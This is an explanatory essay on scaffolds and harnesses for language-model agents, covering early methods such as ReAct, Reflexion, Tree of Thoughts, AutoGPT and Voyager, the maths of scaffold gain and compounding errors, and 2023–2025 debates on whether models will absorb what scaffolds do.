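# Will scaffolding remain a route to AI agents, or will models absorb it?

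## What is a scaffold, and what would it mean for models to replace it?

A scaffold is the code around a language model that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and memory, and feeds results back to it. A model and a scaffold together make up an agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps by acting and observing what happens. Since 2023, researchers and engineers have disagreed about how long such code will matter. Some expect people to keep using it to get models to plan and act, while others consider it a stopgap until models deliberate and plan by themselves. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use the words "scaffold" and "replace" loosely.

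### Language models and deliberation

A language model takes in text and generates more text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Generating each token takes one forward pass, a fixed amount of computation through the model's layers. The new token is added to the text, and the next pass runs on the longer text. The context window is the amount of text the model can process at once. The model keeps nothing between calls. Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, explains in its glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) that a model on its own has no memory and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops.

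A forward pass has a fixed size, so a model that must answer in a single token uses the same amount of computation on easy and hard questions. A model can use more computation by writing out intermediate steps first, because each extra token brings another pass and leaves text for later passes to build on. This written-out reasoning is called a chain of thought. It is the main way a model deliberates, which means working through a problem in steps by planning, checking, backtracking and comparing options. Many writers borrow labels from psychology and call the fast automatic response System 1 and slow stepwise thought System 2. Early models mostly deliberated only when a prompt or a scaffold led them to. Reasoning models, which developers train to deliberate through reinforcement learning, do it unprompted.

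### A minimal agent

The simplest useful scaffold fits in about eight lines. The version below follows the one in *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, a tutorial for beginners by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues.

```
history = [instructions, task]
repeat:
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    command = find_command(reply)
    if command is "exit": stop
    output = run_in_terminal(command)
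    add output to history
```

Suppose the task is to fix main.py, a short program that adds up prices but crashes. On the first round the model receives the instructions and the task, and replies with a sentence of reasoning and a command to print the file. The scaffold picks the command out of the reply, runs it, and adds the file's contents to the history. On the second round the model, which now has the code in its context window, writes a command to run the program. The output is an error message showing that the program tried to read "12.50" as a whole number. On the third round the model writes a command that changes the faulty line to accept decimals. On the fourth it runs the program again and gets the correct total. On the fifth it writes "exit", and the loop stops.

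The model did all the reasoning in this example but never read or edited a file directly. It wrote text five times, working only from the history each time. The test in the fourth round ran only because the model wrote that command. If the model had written "exit" one round earlier, the loop would have stopped with the repair untested.

Loops this simple do useful work. The team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, maintains one called mini-swe-agent. Its core is about 100 lines long, and its only tool is the command line.

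### Five jobs that scaffolds do

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a scaffold as something that mediates between the model and its environment and structures the model's reasoning and planning. Reasoning models are most directly relevant to the second function, structuring reasoning and planning. Dividing the scaffold's work more finely, into five jobs, makes it easier to see what a model might take over.

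Directing deliberation is the job closest to the model's own abilities. A scaffold can require a plan before any action, prompt for criticism of a draft, or search among several attempts. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found five basic patterns. The simplest is ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action, as in the loop above. The others are generating a solution and repairing it after tests, planning and then executing, making several full attempts, and tree search, in which the scaffold keeps several partial solutions and extends the promising ones. Eleven of the 13 agents combine more than one pattern.

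Long tasks require a scaffold to manage context and memory, because the minimal loop adds everything to the history and eventually overflows the context window. Larger scaffolds shorten or summarise old material, which engineers call compaction, and Rombaut counted seven strategies for doing so. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, summarises the conversation automatically as it nears the limit. At the start of each session, it also loads the beginning of a file of notes that the model wrote in earlier sessions. Summaries leave out some information, and Anthropic warns users that instructions they gave only in conversation may be lost.

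A scaffold also connects the model to tools. A model can write a command, but *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is only a proposal, and something else has to validate it, carry it out and return the result. The command line alone is enough for most of what a programmer can do on a computer, but *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, counted 43 separate tools in Claude Code.

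Checking results and limiting permissions belong together because both work whether or not the model follows its instructions. A check might be a test suite that has to pass before the agent may stop. Without one, in Anthropic's words, "the only thing deciding the agent is finished is the agent itself", as in the fourth round of the example. Limits include cost caps, rules that block certain commands, requests for human approval, and a sandbox, which is an isolated environment where commands can do little damage. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes an agent with five independent layers of protection. They range from written instructions, which the model may not follow, to users' own scripts that stop a command before it runs.

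The last job is running many model calls in parallel. A scaffold can start sub-agents, which are separate model runs that each receive a subtask from another run and have their own context window. In Bui's system, a sub-agent starts with an empty history and can use only the tools on its list. The jobs overlap, since a sub-agent that reads forty files and returns one paragraph also saves space in the main context window.

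### "Scaffold" and "harness"

The vocabulary has changed several times, and much of the recent literature calls a scaffold a "harness". LessWrong's *Language model cognitive architecture*, a 2024 entry on a forum where people discuss AI risk, lists "scaffold agents" as another name for systems with a language model as their "cognitive engine". AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, calls scaffolding a "fuzzy term" for code built around a model to extend its capabilities, and excludes changes to the model's internals, such as further training. Barbaste and colleagues trace the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026, along with the popular equation that an agent is a model plus a harness. Anthropic follows this usage, calling Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. In the broad sense, both words mean everything in an agent that is not the model.

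Some authors distinguish the scaffold from the harness, but they draw the line in different places. Barbaste and colleagues call the structural code the scaffold and the finished product that contains it the harness. Bui uses "scaffolding" for whatever assembles the agent before the first prompt and "harness" for whatever runs it afterwards. Hugging Face assigns instructions, tool descriptions and context management to the scaffold and the running of the loop to the harness, whereas Bui places context management in the harness. "Harness" also appears in "evaluation harness", which is the software that runs a finished agent through a benchmark and records the score.

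The answer to the main question could depend on how "harness" is defined. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions: a loop, tools that can alter the environment, context management that depends on the content of the task, and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. A program that only accumulates history fails the third condition. The eight-line loop is not a harness under this definition, so someone could correctly report that a model works "without a harness" even though it still runs inside a scaffold in the broad sense.

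### Measuring what a scaffold adds

An agent's score on a benchmark belongs to the model and the scaffold jointly. Rombaut criticises earlier comparisons on this ground: one study set an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet beside a different agent running DeepSeek-V3, so nobody could tell which part caused the difference. The remedy is to change one part at a time. The maintainers of SWE-bench run every model in mini-swe-agent for one of their leaderboards, which holds the scaffold constant and compares models. To compare scaffolds, one holds the model constant instead. The scaffold gain is

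G(m, s) = A(m, s) − A(m, s₀)

where A is accuracy (the share of tasks solved), m is the model, s is the scaffold under study and s₀ is a minimal scaffold such as the loop above. Two invented models show how it works.

| | Accuracy in minimal scaffold | Accuracy in elaborate scaffold | Scaffold gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 55% | 15 points | 60 points |
| Model B | 88% | 90% | 2 points | 12 points |

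Model B may already do by itself most of what the scaffold did for model A, but the last column gives a reason for caution. Model A's scaffold recovered a net 15 of the 60 available points, or a quarter, and model B's recovered 2 of 12, or a sixth. Those shares differ much less than the raw gains do.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, write the gain in a form that brings out a second effect. Let p₀ be accuracy in the baseline scaffold, r the share of failed tasks that the new scaffold rescues, and q the share of solved tasks that it spoils. Then

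G = (1 − p₀)r − p₀q

Suppose the elaborate scaffold rescues 30% of model A's failures and spoils 7.5% of its successes. Out of 100 tasks it gains 18 and loses 3, which gives the 15 points in the table. At the same rates, model B would gain 3.6 tasks and lose 6.6, a net loss of 3 points, because it has fewer failures to rescue and more successes to spoil. To reach model B's gain of 2 points at the same rescue rate, the scaffold would have to spoil fewer than 2% of its successes. Real gains are also net of losses. When Xia and colleagues added their own scaffold to a strong model running in a minimal scaffold, rescues added 13.0 points and regressions subtracted 9.7, for a net gain of 3.2 after rounding.

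Plotting gain against baseline accuracy also creates a statistical problem, because the baseline score appears on both axes. A model with an unlucky baseline run looks weak and also looks as if the scaffold helped it a great deal. After correcting for this, *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, still found an association, but each additional point of baseline accuracy went with only 0.065 points less benefit. If that slope held for models A and B, whose baselines are 48 points apart, their gains would differ by about 3 points instead of 13. The comparison was exploratory and covered one set of tasks, so the slope may well differ on others. Still, a falling gain is weaker evidence that a model has absorbed its scaffold than it first appears.

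### Three meanings of "superseded"

People who predict that models will supersede scaffolds may mean that scaffolds will stop raising scores, so that G falls to about zero for any scaffold anyone tries. The developers of mini-swe-agent hold a similar view. In 2024 they put much of their effort into special tools and interfaces for an earlier agent. A year later, *The minimal AI software engineering agent* says models have improved so much that "a lot of this is not needed at all". It reports that their new 100-line program solves more than 74% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. This supports the claim that coding agents can do without much of the earlier scaffolding, but people designed those 100 lines, and the agent still needs them to run.

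Replacing scaffolds could also mean that models design them instead of people. Xia and colleagues' system is a step in that direction. It compares successful and failed runs of the same task, drafts rules that give the agent advice in particular circumstances, discards those that fire too indiscriminately, and adds the rest to the scaffold. This automation produces more code outside the model, and that code raises scores. The result is evidence that scaffolds still help and that engineers don't need to write them by hand.

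Most literally, for models to replace scaffolds would mean that no external code is left. Scaffold gain cannot show whether this has happened, because its baseline, s₀, is itself a scaffold. A gain of zero means that an elaborate scaffold does no better than the eight-line loop. Without those eight lines, the model in the earlier example writes a command to print main.py, but the command never runs. Guo and colleagues expect developers to train models to do more planning, tool use, checking and recovery by themselves, without a scaffold making them do it. They add that this "does not eliminate the harness" and leave open how much behaviour should stay outside the model. A system with no outside code would leave engineers nothing to design, but they could also have nothing left to design in a system that still has some.

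People also keep scaffolds for reasons other than accuracy. A company could have good reason to require human approval before an agent deletes files, even if that rule lowered the agent's score. Barbaste and colleagues argue that large commercial agents differ from the 100-line version mainly in safety, error recovery, cost control and extensibility, and much less in how many tasks they complete. Their comparison of scores is rough because it relies on developers' own figures for different models at different dates. But if they are right, scaffolding could stop improving benchmark scores while most of the code in these products remained.

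## How did early scaffolds make models deliberate, and how well did they work?

Between 2022 and 2024, the best-known scaffolds mainly directed the model's deliberation, the first of the five jobs. ReAct, Reflexion, Tree of Thoughts and AutoGPT stand out, and all four left the model itself unchanged.

### ReAct: a thought before each action

Earlier prompting methods mostly got a model either to reason or to act. A model that only reasoned could build a long argument on an invented fact, and one that only acted tended to lose track of its goal. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined the two. Its prompt contains a few handwritten examples in which someone solves a similar task by repeating a cycle of thought, action and observation, and the model continues the pattern. It writes a thought, such as which article to look up and why, and then an action, such as a Wikipedia search.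 The scaffold runs the search and returns the result as an observation, as in the minimal loop. The thought only gives later steps text to build on and has no effect on the outside world.

The thoughts helped most on long tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the best of six ReAct prompts solved 71% of 134 games, compared with 45% for the best of six prompts without thoughts. The choice of examples also mattered, since the six ReAct prompts averaged only 57%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for plain chain of thought with no lookups. Yao and colleagues read 50 failures of each method. Invented facts or thoughts accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain of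 thought, partly because the model got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for the gains. It attributes ReAct's performance on tasks like ALFWorld to the close similarity between the prompt's examples and the task, and in its experiments even swapping in synonyms affected the results. If that is right, part of the apparent benefit of interleaved reasoning came from showing the model nearly finished solutions.

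### Reflexion: a written lesson after each failure

A ReAct agent that failed a task started its next attempt with no record of the first. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a way to carry lessons from one attempt to the next. An evaluator judges each attempt, and after a failure, the model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short lesson. The scaffold then resets the task and starts again with the lesson in the prompt, usually keeping only the last one to three lessons to save space.

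In one example, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first attempt it finds a mug on desk 1, where there is also a lamp, but then goes to desk 2, tries to use a lamp that isn't there, and fails. It concludes that it should have looked for the lamp first, and notes that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt it goes straight to desk 1, picks up the mug and switches on the lamp. The diagnosis is doubtful, since the order of the search hardly mattered, but the agent still had the lamp's location on the next attempt because the lesson included it.

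With up to 12 attempts per game, the agent solved 130 of the 134 ALFWorld games. GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programs, but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar benchmark. Shinn and colleagues identified the evaluator as the likely cause of the drop. For programming, it was a set of tests that the model had written itself. Among programs that passed these tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP, so on MBPP the agent often stopped with a faulty program.

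Another experiment, on 50 hard programming problems in Rust, measured the effects of the lessons and the tests separately. GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems in a single attempt and 68% with both tests and lessons. It still solved 60% with tests alone, but only 52% with lessons alone, because it kept editing programs that already worked.

### Tree of Thoughts: searching partial solutions

ReAct and Reflexion pursue one approach at a time. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had the scaffold keep track of several partial solutions at once, an idea they took from problem-solving programs of the 1950s. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic, using each number once, to make 24.

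Take the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. The scaffold divides the solution into three steps, each an equation that replaces two numbers with one. At every step it asks the model to propose next equations. It then asks the model, three times for each proposal, whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24, and the model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The scaffold keeps the five best-scoring candidates and drops the rest. Part of the tree looks like this, with the verdicts that a perfectly accurate scorer would give:

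| Step | Proposed equation | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes |
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes |
| 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 2, from 4, 4, 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | Yes |
| 2, from 4, 4, 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | No |
| 3, from 4, 6 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | Solved |

If a single chain of thought opens with a wrong step, such as 4 + 9, it can't solve the puzzle, because nothing makes the model go back and try another. About 60% of GPT-4's chains failed at the first equation. On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4% with ordinary chain of thought and 74% with tree search. Tree search solved 45% when the scaffold kept only one candidate per step.

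Yao and colleagues report that the search generated about 5,500 tokens and cost $0.74 per puzzle, compared with roughly 67 tokens for a single chain of thought. Their settings also allow an estimate in model calls. If each request for next equations yields eight candidates, the scaffold makes 11 requests, one at the first step and five at each of the next two, and scores 88 candidates three times each. Counting every score as a call, that makes 275 calls, where chain of thought needs one. The tree's advantage came from more than extra computation, since spending a similar number of tokens on 100 separate chains raised chain of thought to only 49%, even when a puzzle counted as solved if any chain got it right.

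Reasoning models now do much of this search within their own chain of thought. In *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, Parashar, Olson and colleagues (2025) tested two early OpenAI reasoning models on the Game of 24 with no external search, and o1 solved 73% and o1-mini 77%. GPT-4o, which isn't trained to reason this way, solved 14% with chain of thought and 62% with tree search. These are 2024 models, so the scores probably understate what current ones can do. The four-number game is also small. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) counts 1,152 possible search paths, and *ChainSearch* (2026) uses a six-number version with over 5,400 times as many possible states. Reasoning models can also cost up to 60 times as much to run as ordinary ones, according to Parashar and colleagues.

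Tree search also depends on a model that can propose good steps and recognise them. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered scores from 6% to 1% on Game of 24, while using about 4,500 times as many tokens, and from 80% to 60% on school mathematics problems. The form of search matters too. *ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran ten strategies 30 times each on GPT-4.1 Nano across six tasks. A tree search that advanced several candidates together averaged 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for chain of thought. A version that followed one branch to its end before trying another averaged 0.09, which was lower than asking for the answer directly.

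### AutoGPT and Voyager

AutoGPT, an open-source program that became popular in 2023, was more ambitious. The user gives it a broad goal, which the model breaks into a list of subgoals. The scaffold runs a ReAct-style loop on each subgoal, and the model updates the list as it goes. In principle, this turns a chatbot into an agent that can pursue any goal unattended.

The clearest measurements of AutoGPT come from a rival project. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Voyager, an agent for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft better and better tools, and adapted AutoGPT to the same game for comparison. Both ran on GPT-4. AutoGPT reached iron tools in all three runs, but it needed 92 rounds of prompting on average to make a wooden tool, where Voyager needed 6. On four unfamiliar tasks in a new world, with three attempts at each, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts,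 while AutoGPT and a plain ReAct agent each failed all 12. Voyager's scaffold gain over ReAct was therefore 100 percentage points, the largest possible, though the comparison used very few attempts and was run by Voyager's own developers.

Voyager's scaffold has three main parts. An automatic curriculum prompts GPT-4 to propose the next task based on the agent's inventory, location and completed tasks. GPT-4 then writes a program for the task, and the scaffold runs it in the game and returns any error messages. A second GPT-4 call checks the agent's state to judge whether the task is complete. If not, it suggests a correction, and after four failed rounds the agent moves on to another task. The scaffold stores programs that pass in a skill library and retrieves the five most relevant for each new task.

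Wang and colleagues removed or replaced these parts in turn. With a random curriculum, the agent discovered 93% fewer kinds of item, because many tasks came up before it could do them. Without the completion check, it discovered 73% fewer. Removing the skill library made less difference at first, but progress levelled off in the later stages. The model also mattered. With GPT-4 writing the programs, the agent obtained 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5.

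Of the two agents, Voyager is the better evidence for scaffolding, because it took a fixed model from failing every unfamiliar task to completing all of them, and the ablations show which code was responsible. AutoGPT's general-purpose planning loop added little to the same model, which counts against scaffolding and suggests that writing out subgoals does not make a model good at choosing them or at noticing when they are done. However, AutoGPT completed 4 of the 12 attempts once Wang and colleagues gave it Voyager's skill library, so at least part of its failure came from what its scaffold lacked.

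### Models reviewing their own answers

Reflexion and Voyager both have the model assess its own work, but they also give it outside information, such as test results or the contents of the agent's inventory. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested models without such information in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked each model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again. After two rounds, every model they tested scored lower on every benchmark than it had at first. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice common-sense questions, where asking it to find problems often pushed it towards a plausible wrong option.

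GPT-4 was in the same position as model B in the previous section. Even if reviewing its answers had fixed half of its errors on the mathematics problems, its accuracy would have improved only if the review had turned fewer than 2.4% of its correct answers into wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues found three reasons why the gains reported in earlier studies were too high. One was that some experiments, including Reflexion's on HotpotQA, used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This kept the model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one, but nobody has the correct answers in real use. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the correct answers were used this way and fell to 74.7% when they weren't.

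Debate among several copies of a model beat a single answer, scoring 83.0% with nine responses, but a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. A weak first prompt can also make self-correction look more useful than it is. In one task, the model had to write a passage using every word on a list, but only the later feedback made clear that every word was required. When the first prompt stated that requirement, one call reached 81.8% coverage, and adding self-correction reduced it to 75.1%.

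These results do not undermine Reflexion's programming scores, which came from running code. The results also concern models that predate reasoning training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on an open reasoning model, describes backtracking and self-correction as advantages of reasoning models that are rare in other models.

### How errors compound

Errors matter more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent usually has to get many steps right in a row. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that is 95% reliable per step completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable completes it 82% of the time. Reaching 90% requires about 99.5% reliability per step.

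A checker changes this calculation by catching a failed step before the next one builds on it. Suppose the scaffold checks every step, retries each rejected step once, and accepts the second result. Let c be the share of bad steps that the checker rejects and f the share of good steps that it rejects by mistake. If a retry is as likely to succeed as a first try, reliability per step becomes

p′ = p + p(1 − p)(c − f)

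The effect over 20 steps depends on how well the checker tells good steps from bad ones.

| Checker | Success over 20 steps, p = 95% | Success over 20 steps, p = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 82% |
| Rejects half of the bad steps and half of the good ones | 36% | 82% |
| Rejects half of the bad steps and no good ones | 59% | 90% |
| Rejects all bad steps and no good ones | 95% | 99.8% |

A checker that rejects good and bad steps equally often adds computation without improving reliability, and one that rejects good steps more often than bad ones reduces reliability. Some tasks allow near-perfect checks. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a standard algebra program to verify Game of 24 answers exactly. When Potamitis and colleagues replaced the model's own scoring of partial solutions in that game with exact scoring, all three search methods they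 tried solved more puzzles, and their results varied less between runs.

Even a perfect checker helps only if the agent can undo the failed step and a retry has a real chance of succeeding. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file, for example, can't undo the mistake. Models also tend to fail repeatedly on the same problems. With 100 chains of thought per puzzle and an exact check, GPT-4 solved 49% of Game of 24 puzzles. If every attempt at every puzzle had had a 4% chance of success, it would have solved about 98%, so its chance on many puzzles must have been far below 4%.

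## What are the arguments for and against scaffolding as a lasting route?

Early results allowed opposite conclusions. GPT-4 completed every unfamiliar Minecraft task inside Voyager and none inside AutoGPT. Some people took this as a sign that better scaffolds would get much more out of the same model, while others expected better models to make scaffolds unnecessary. Most of the arguments date from 2023 to 2025 and come from people who work on AI or its risks. Some of these people also favoured scaffolds because people can read an agent's intermediate steps, but that is separate from whether scaffolds will keep making agents more capable.

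### Adding what a model lacks

Seth Herd, a neuroscientist who had spent about 20 years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, made a detailed case for scaffolds in 2023. He compared a language model to a person who speaks excellently and automatically but cannot pursue goals or remember particular experiences. The control needed to pursue goals, which psychologists call executive function, includes choosing a subgoal, judging whether an attempt worked, and noticing when one keeps repeating the same steps. With a chatbot, the user does all of this by deciding what to ask, judging the answer and trying another prompt. A scaffold such as AutoGPT does it with code and further model calls.

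Herd expected the added abilities to reinforce one another. Suppose an agent has to order a hairbrush online and fails at the checkout. The scaffold can prompt the model to identify which part of the task went wrong, then search its records for earlier purchases on similar sites. If the agent couldn't find a hairbrush at all, the scaffold can instead search for records in which a shop used another name for the product. Control makes memory more useful by choosing what to look up, and memory makes control easier because the context window then holds only the relevant records.

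The Reflexion experiment on 50 Rust problems is a small test of this idea, if its tests count as control and its written lessons as memory. Tests alone left GPT-4's score unchanged at 60%, and lessons alone lowered it to 52%. Together they raised it to 68%, which is 16 points, or eight problems, above the 52% expected if the two effects simply added up. Chance may explain some of that difference, but it is in the direction Herd predicted.

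Weak parts can also make each other worse. An agent that misjudges its own success writes false lessons into its memory, and those lessons misdirect its next attempt. AutoGPT combined subgoals with a loop for pursuing them, but it still did poorly in Minecraft.

Even where the parts reinforce one another, they don't necessarily have to stay outside the model. Herd wrote that a model by itself gets one forward pass to make a decision, but that is true only if the model must answer without a chain of thought. He identified what models lacked in 2023 but did not establish whether training could supply it.

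Critics of scaffolding thought training was the better way to add abilities. One complaint from 2024 is that scaffolds repeat the mistakes of neuro-symbolic AI, which tried to join neural networks to hand-written rules and logic. On this view, engineers who can't build an ability into a system attach an imitation of it, and the result is always a kludge. Training everything together should work better because each part can make full use of the others. This makes Herd's argument a case for training, because if memory and control reinforce each other, a network that learns both at once may gain more from the combination than two components that can only exchange text.

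The complaint goes too far if it means that such systems never work, since Voyager did. Its proponent later conceded that some form of scaffolding would probably work, and doubted only that it would match direct training. Another participant replied that a kludge might be good enough for a while. Scaffolds could be useful even if they are temporary, because a scaffolded model that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and reads the results could help researchers find a better training method, which would then build more of the reasoning into the next model.

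### Does the model set a ceiling?

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes on AI strategy, argued in 2023 that scaffolding and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular use) complement each other. He compared fine-tuning to on-the-job training and scaffolding to good management. Scaffolding would be pointless only if the most trivial scaffold performed about as well as any other, which he found implausible, at least in the short term. He also thought a model trained to imitate human text was unlikely to be the best possible model for use inside a scaffold, so some further training should help too.

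In the notation used earlier, the first step is that the best available scaffold s gives A(m, s) at least as high as A(m, s₀). This is true by definition, because the minimal scaffold is one of the candidates, but it leaves open how large the gain is and whether finding that scaffold is worth the effort. The second step could even make a scaffold obsolete sooner, because training a model inside a scaffold that makes it plan may also teach it to plan in the minimal loop. Similarly, employees who have learned their jobs need less supervision, although their firm still needs someone to approve payments. Fine-tuning can therefore complement scaffolding in this year's product but replace some of it over several years.

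Cotton-Barratt also argued that a model doesn't have a fixed amount of latent ability that limits what the best scaffold can achieve, because a scaffold can contain any program, even a complete hand-written AI system of the older kind. He called this example wildly impractical and meant it only as a thought experiment.

The thought experiment succeeds, but it proves very little about language models. A short program can try every possibility in the Game of 24, so a scaffold that contains the program solves every solvable puzzle, even with a model that answers at random. The scaffold removes the ceiling by making the model irrelevant. For tasks that nobody knows how to program, such as choosing a promising line of research, the ability still has to come from the model.

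His more useful argument concerns the limited computation in each forward pass. His example was finding the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit number. A model can't do that in one pass, and he thought that letting it write a long answer wouldn't help much by default. Something has to break the problem into parts and make sure that each pass sees the right part. In 2023 a prompt or a scaffold usually did this, but a model that has learned to lay out its own work can do it too. The argument therefore shows that hard problems need structure, but not where that structure must come from.

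Cotton-Barratt admitted that how much scaffolds could improve was an empirical question. He thought easy improvements might remain because developers had invested far less in scaffolds than in models. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, similarly argued that year that if companies spent billions on models and only millions on agents, small further investments in agents could raise performance a great deal.

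### Do experts think in loops?

Herd's case drew on the human mind, and Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher with a background in neuroscience, questioned the comparison in 2024. He agreed that memory and planning are crucial, but doubted that people think by repeating a fixed cycle such as perceive, think, act, or that better cycles explain why some people think better than others. He argued that education teaches facts but seems to leave a person's basic way of reasoning unchanged, and that courses in critical thinking or explicit probabilistic reasoning have achieved little. Experts choose among practised tricks as the situation requires, mostly without conscious deliberation. Millidge concluded that training a model directly on its environment was more promising than working out the best cycle by hand. He added that the agents of the time seemed limited by their models in a way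 that no scaffold had fixed.

Millidge offered this as a tentative thought, and his evidence about education is informal. A person who learns a procedure has to remember to follow it and may skip steps under pressure, while a program runs every step every time. The difficulty people have in internalizing a loop is therefore weak evidence about loops that a computer runs. People also keep procedures outside their heads when their work has to be reliable, which is why even expert pilots read from checklists.

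His objection is more convincing for scaffolds that direct how a model reasons. Requiring a model to answer and then criticise its answer can add a step it doesn't need, as when GPT-4 reviewed its mathematics answers and scored lower. The objection doesn't apply to a sandbox or a cost limit, because nobody adds those to imitate an expert's thinking.

The main obstacle to Millidge's alternative, as he said himself, is that training needs strong, reliable and fast feedback, which many fields don't offer. Scaffolds have the same problem in those fields, since a scaffold's checker also needs some way to tell good steps from bad ones. But a scaffold can still bring in a human reviewer at the right moment, and a person can judge a few cases that would be far too few to train on.

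### Two forecasts from 2023

Christiano's argument about investment led to a public exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum about AI risk. Christiano had described agents as collections of model calls that each solve a task people can understand and pass on the results in readable form. Habryka replied that this barely described existing systems. He said that breaking up tasks like this improved performance on almost nothing, and that AutoGPT "does not actually work". He distinguished this kind of decomposition, in which one process starts another to solve a subproblem, from ordinary prompting that encourages a model to think.

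Habryka's best guess was that end-to-end training in complicated, game-like environments would be the fastest path to agents. Developers already trained models on human ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He thought RLHF favoured short replies and so pushed planning inside the model. He expected developers to go further and use game-like environments to teach models long-term planning.

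Christiano saw the trend differently. He argued that models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning, which they seemed to have learned to do almost entirely by copying humans, without needing reinforcement learning to teach them new strategies. Habryka answered that OpenAI's programming model Codex produced whole programs in one go, which looked nothing like the steps a human would take. He also pointed to the huge range of facts that models had learned. Christiano replied that people had written down almost all of those facts, so they didn't support either side.

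Their forecasts are specific enough to compare with later events, though neither man set a date, a benchmark or a threshold.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | The gap between immediate answers and answers that use chain of thought, tools or decomposition will keep growing | On tasks that are hard for the models of the day, the gap shrinks |
| Christiano | There is a 50% chance that splitting a task among calls that each see only part of the context will obviously help about as much as chain of thought | Neither outcome alone, since a 50% forecast gets the same score either way |
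| Christiano | End-to-end training will make at most a marginal difference to performance, probably smaller than that of RLHF | Models trained on task success do far better than the same models without that training |
| Christiano | Models trained on task success will still use reasoning steps, subtasks and tools that look familiar to people | Such models succeed through steps that people can't follow |
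| Habryka | Developers will do more end-to-end training, and it will make a big difference to performance | Developers try it at scale and gain little |
| Habryka | Chain of thought will become a less faithful record of a model's reasoning, and processes inside the model will take over its work | Strong models still need to write out their reasoning, and what they write matches how they reach their answers |

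Christiano and Habryka disagree directly about how much end-to-end training helps. Habryka was not very confident that the gain would be large, but reasoning models have since supported his view. Such training could also fulfill Christiano's first forecast, because improving a model's chain of thought widens the gap between answering at once and thinking first. A growing gap is therefore weak evidence for external scaffolds unless we also know whether a scaffold or the model directs the thinking.

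"Internalise" also has two meanings in this exchange. A model can learn to write out a plan without a scaffold telling it to, or it can learn to plan within its forward passes and write nothing. Habryka predicted both. A later critic objected to the second prediction, arguing that models of the current type are poor at combining several facts in sequence without writing anything down, and that larger ones seemed only slightly better. The reply was that models answer many fairly difficult questions correctly even when they must give the answer first, so they need visible reasoning only for the hardest problems they can solve. Both observations can be true, because as models improve, they stop needing written steps for problems that used to be hard, and people give them harder ones.

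Christiano did not expect scaffolds to stay unchanged. He preferred to use chain of thought and decomposition to improve a model's performance, then train the model on the improved results. Developers could repeat this with each new model m for as long as the scaffold still added something (G(m, s) > 0). Cotton-Barratt described a similar cycle, in which a model reflects at length and its successor learns from the conclusions. He guessed that each round might cost between $100 million and $100 billion, and he did not know how much a round would gain. In such a cycle, scaffolding has a lasting role as a source of training material, even though each model absorbs much of what the last scaffold did.

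### The bitter lesson

Many of these disagreements reflect an older argument about AI research in general. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of the field that general methods able to use more computation win by a large margin in the long run. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems, which always helps at first, but progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from an approach that uses far more computation. He called the lesson bitter because these breakthroughs defeat the approach researchers had favoured.

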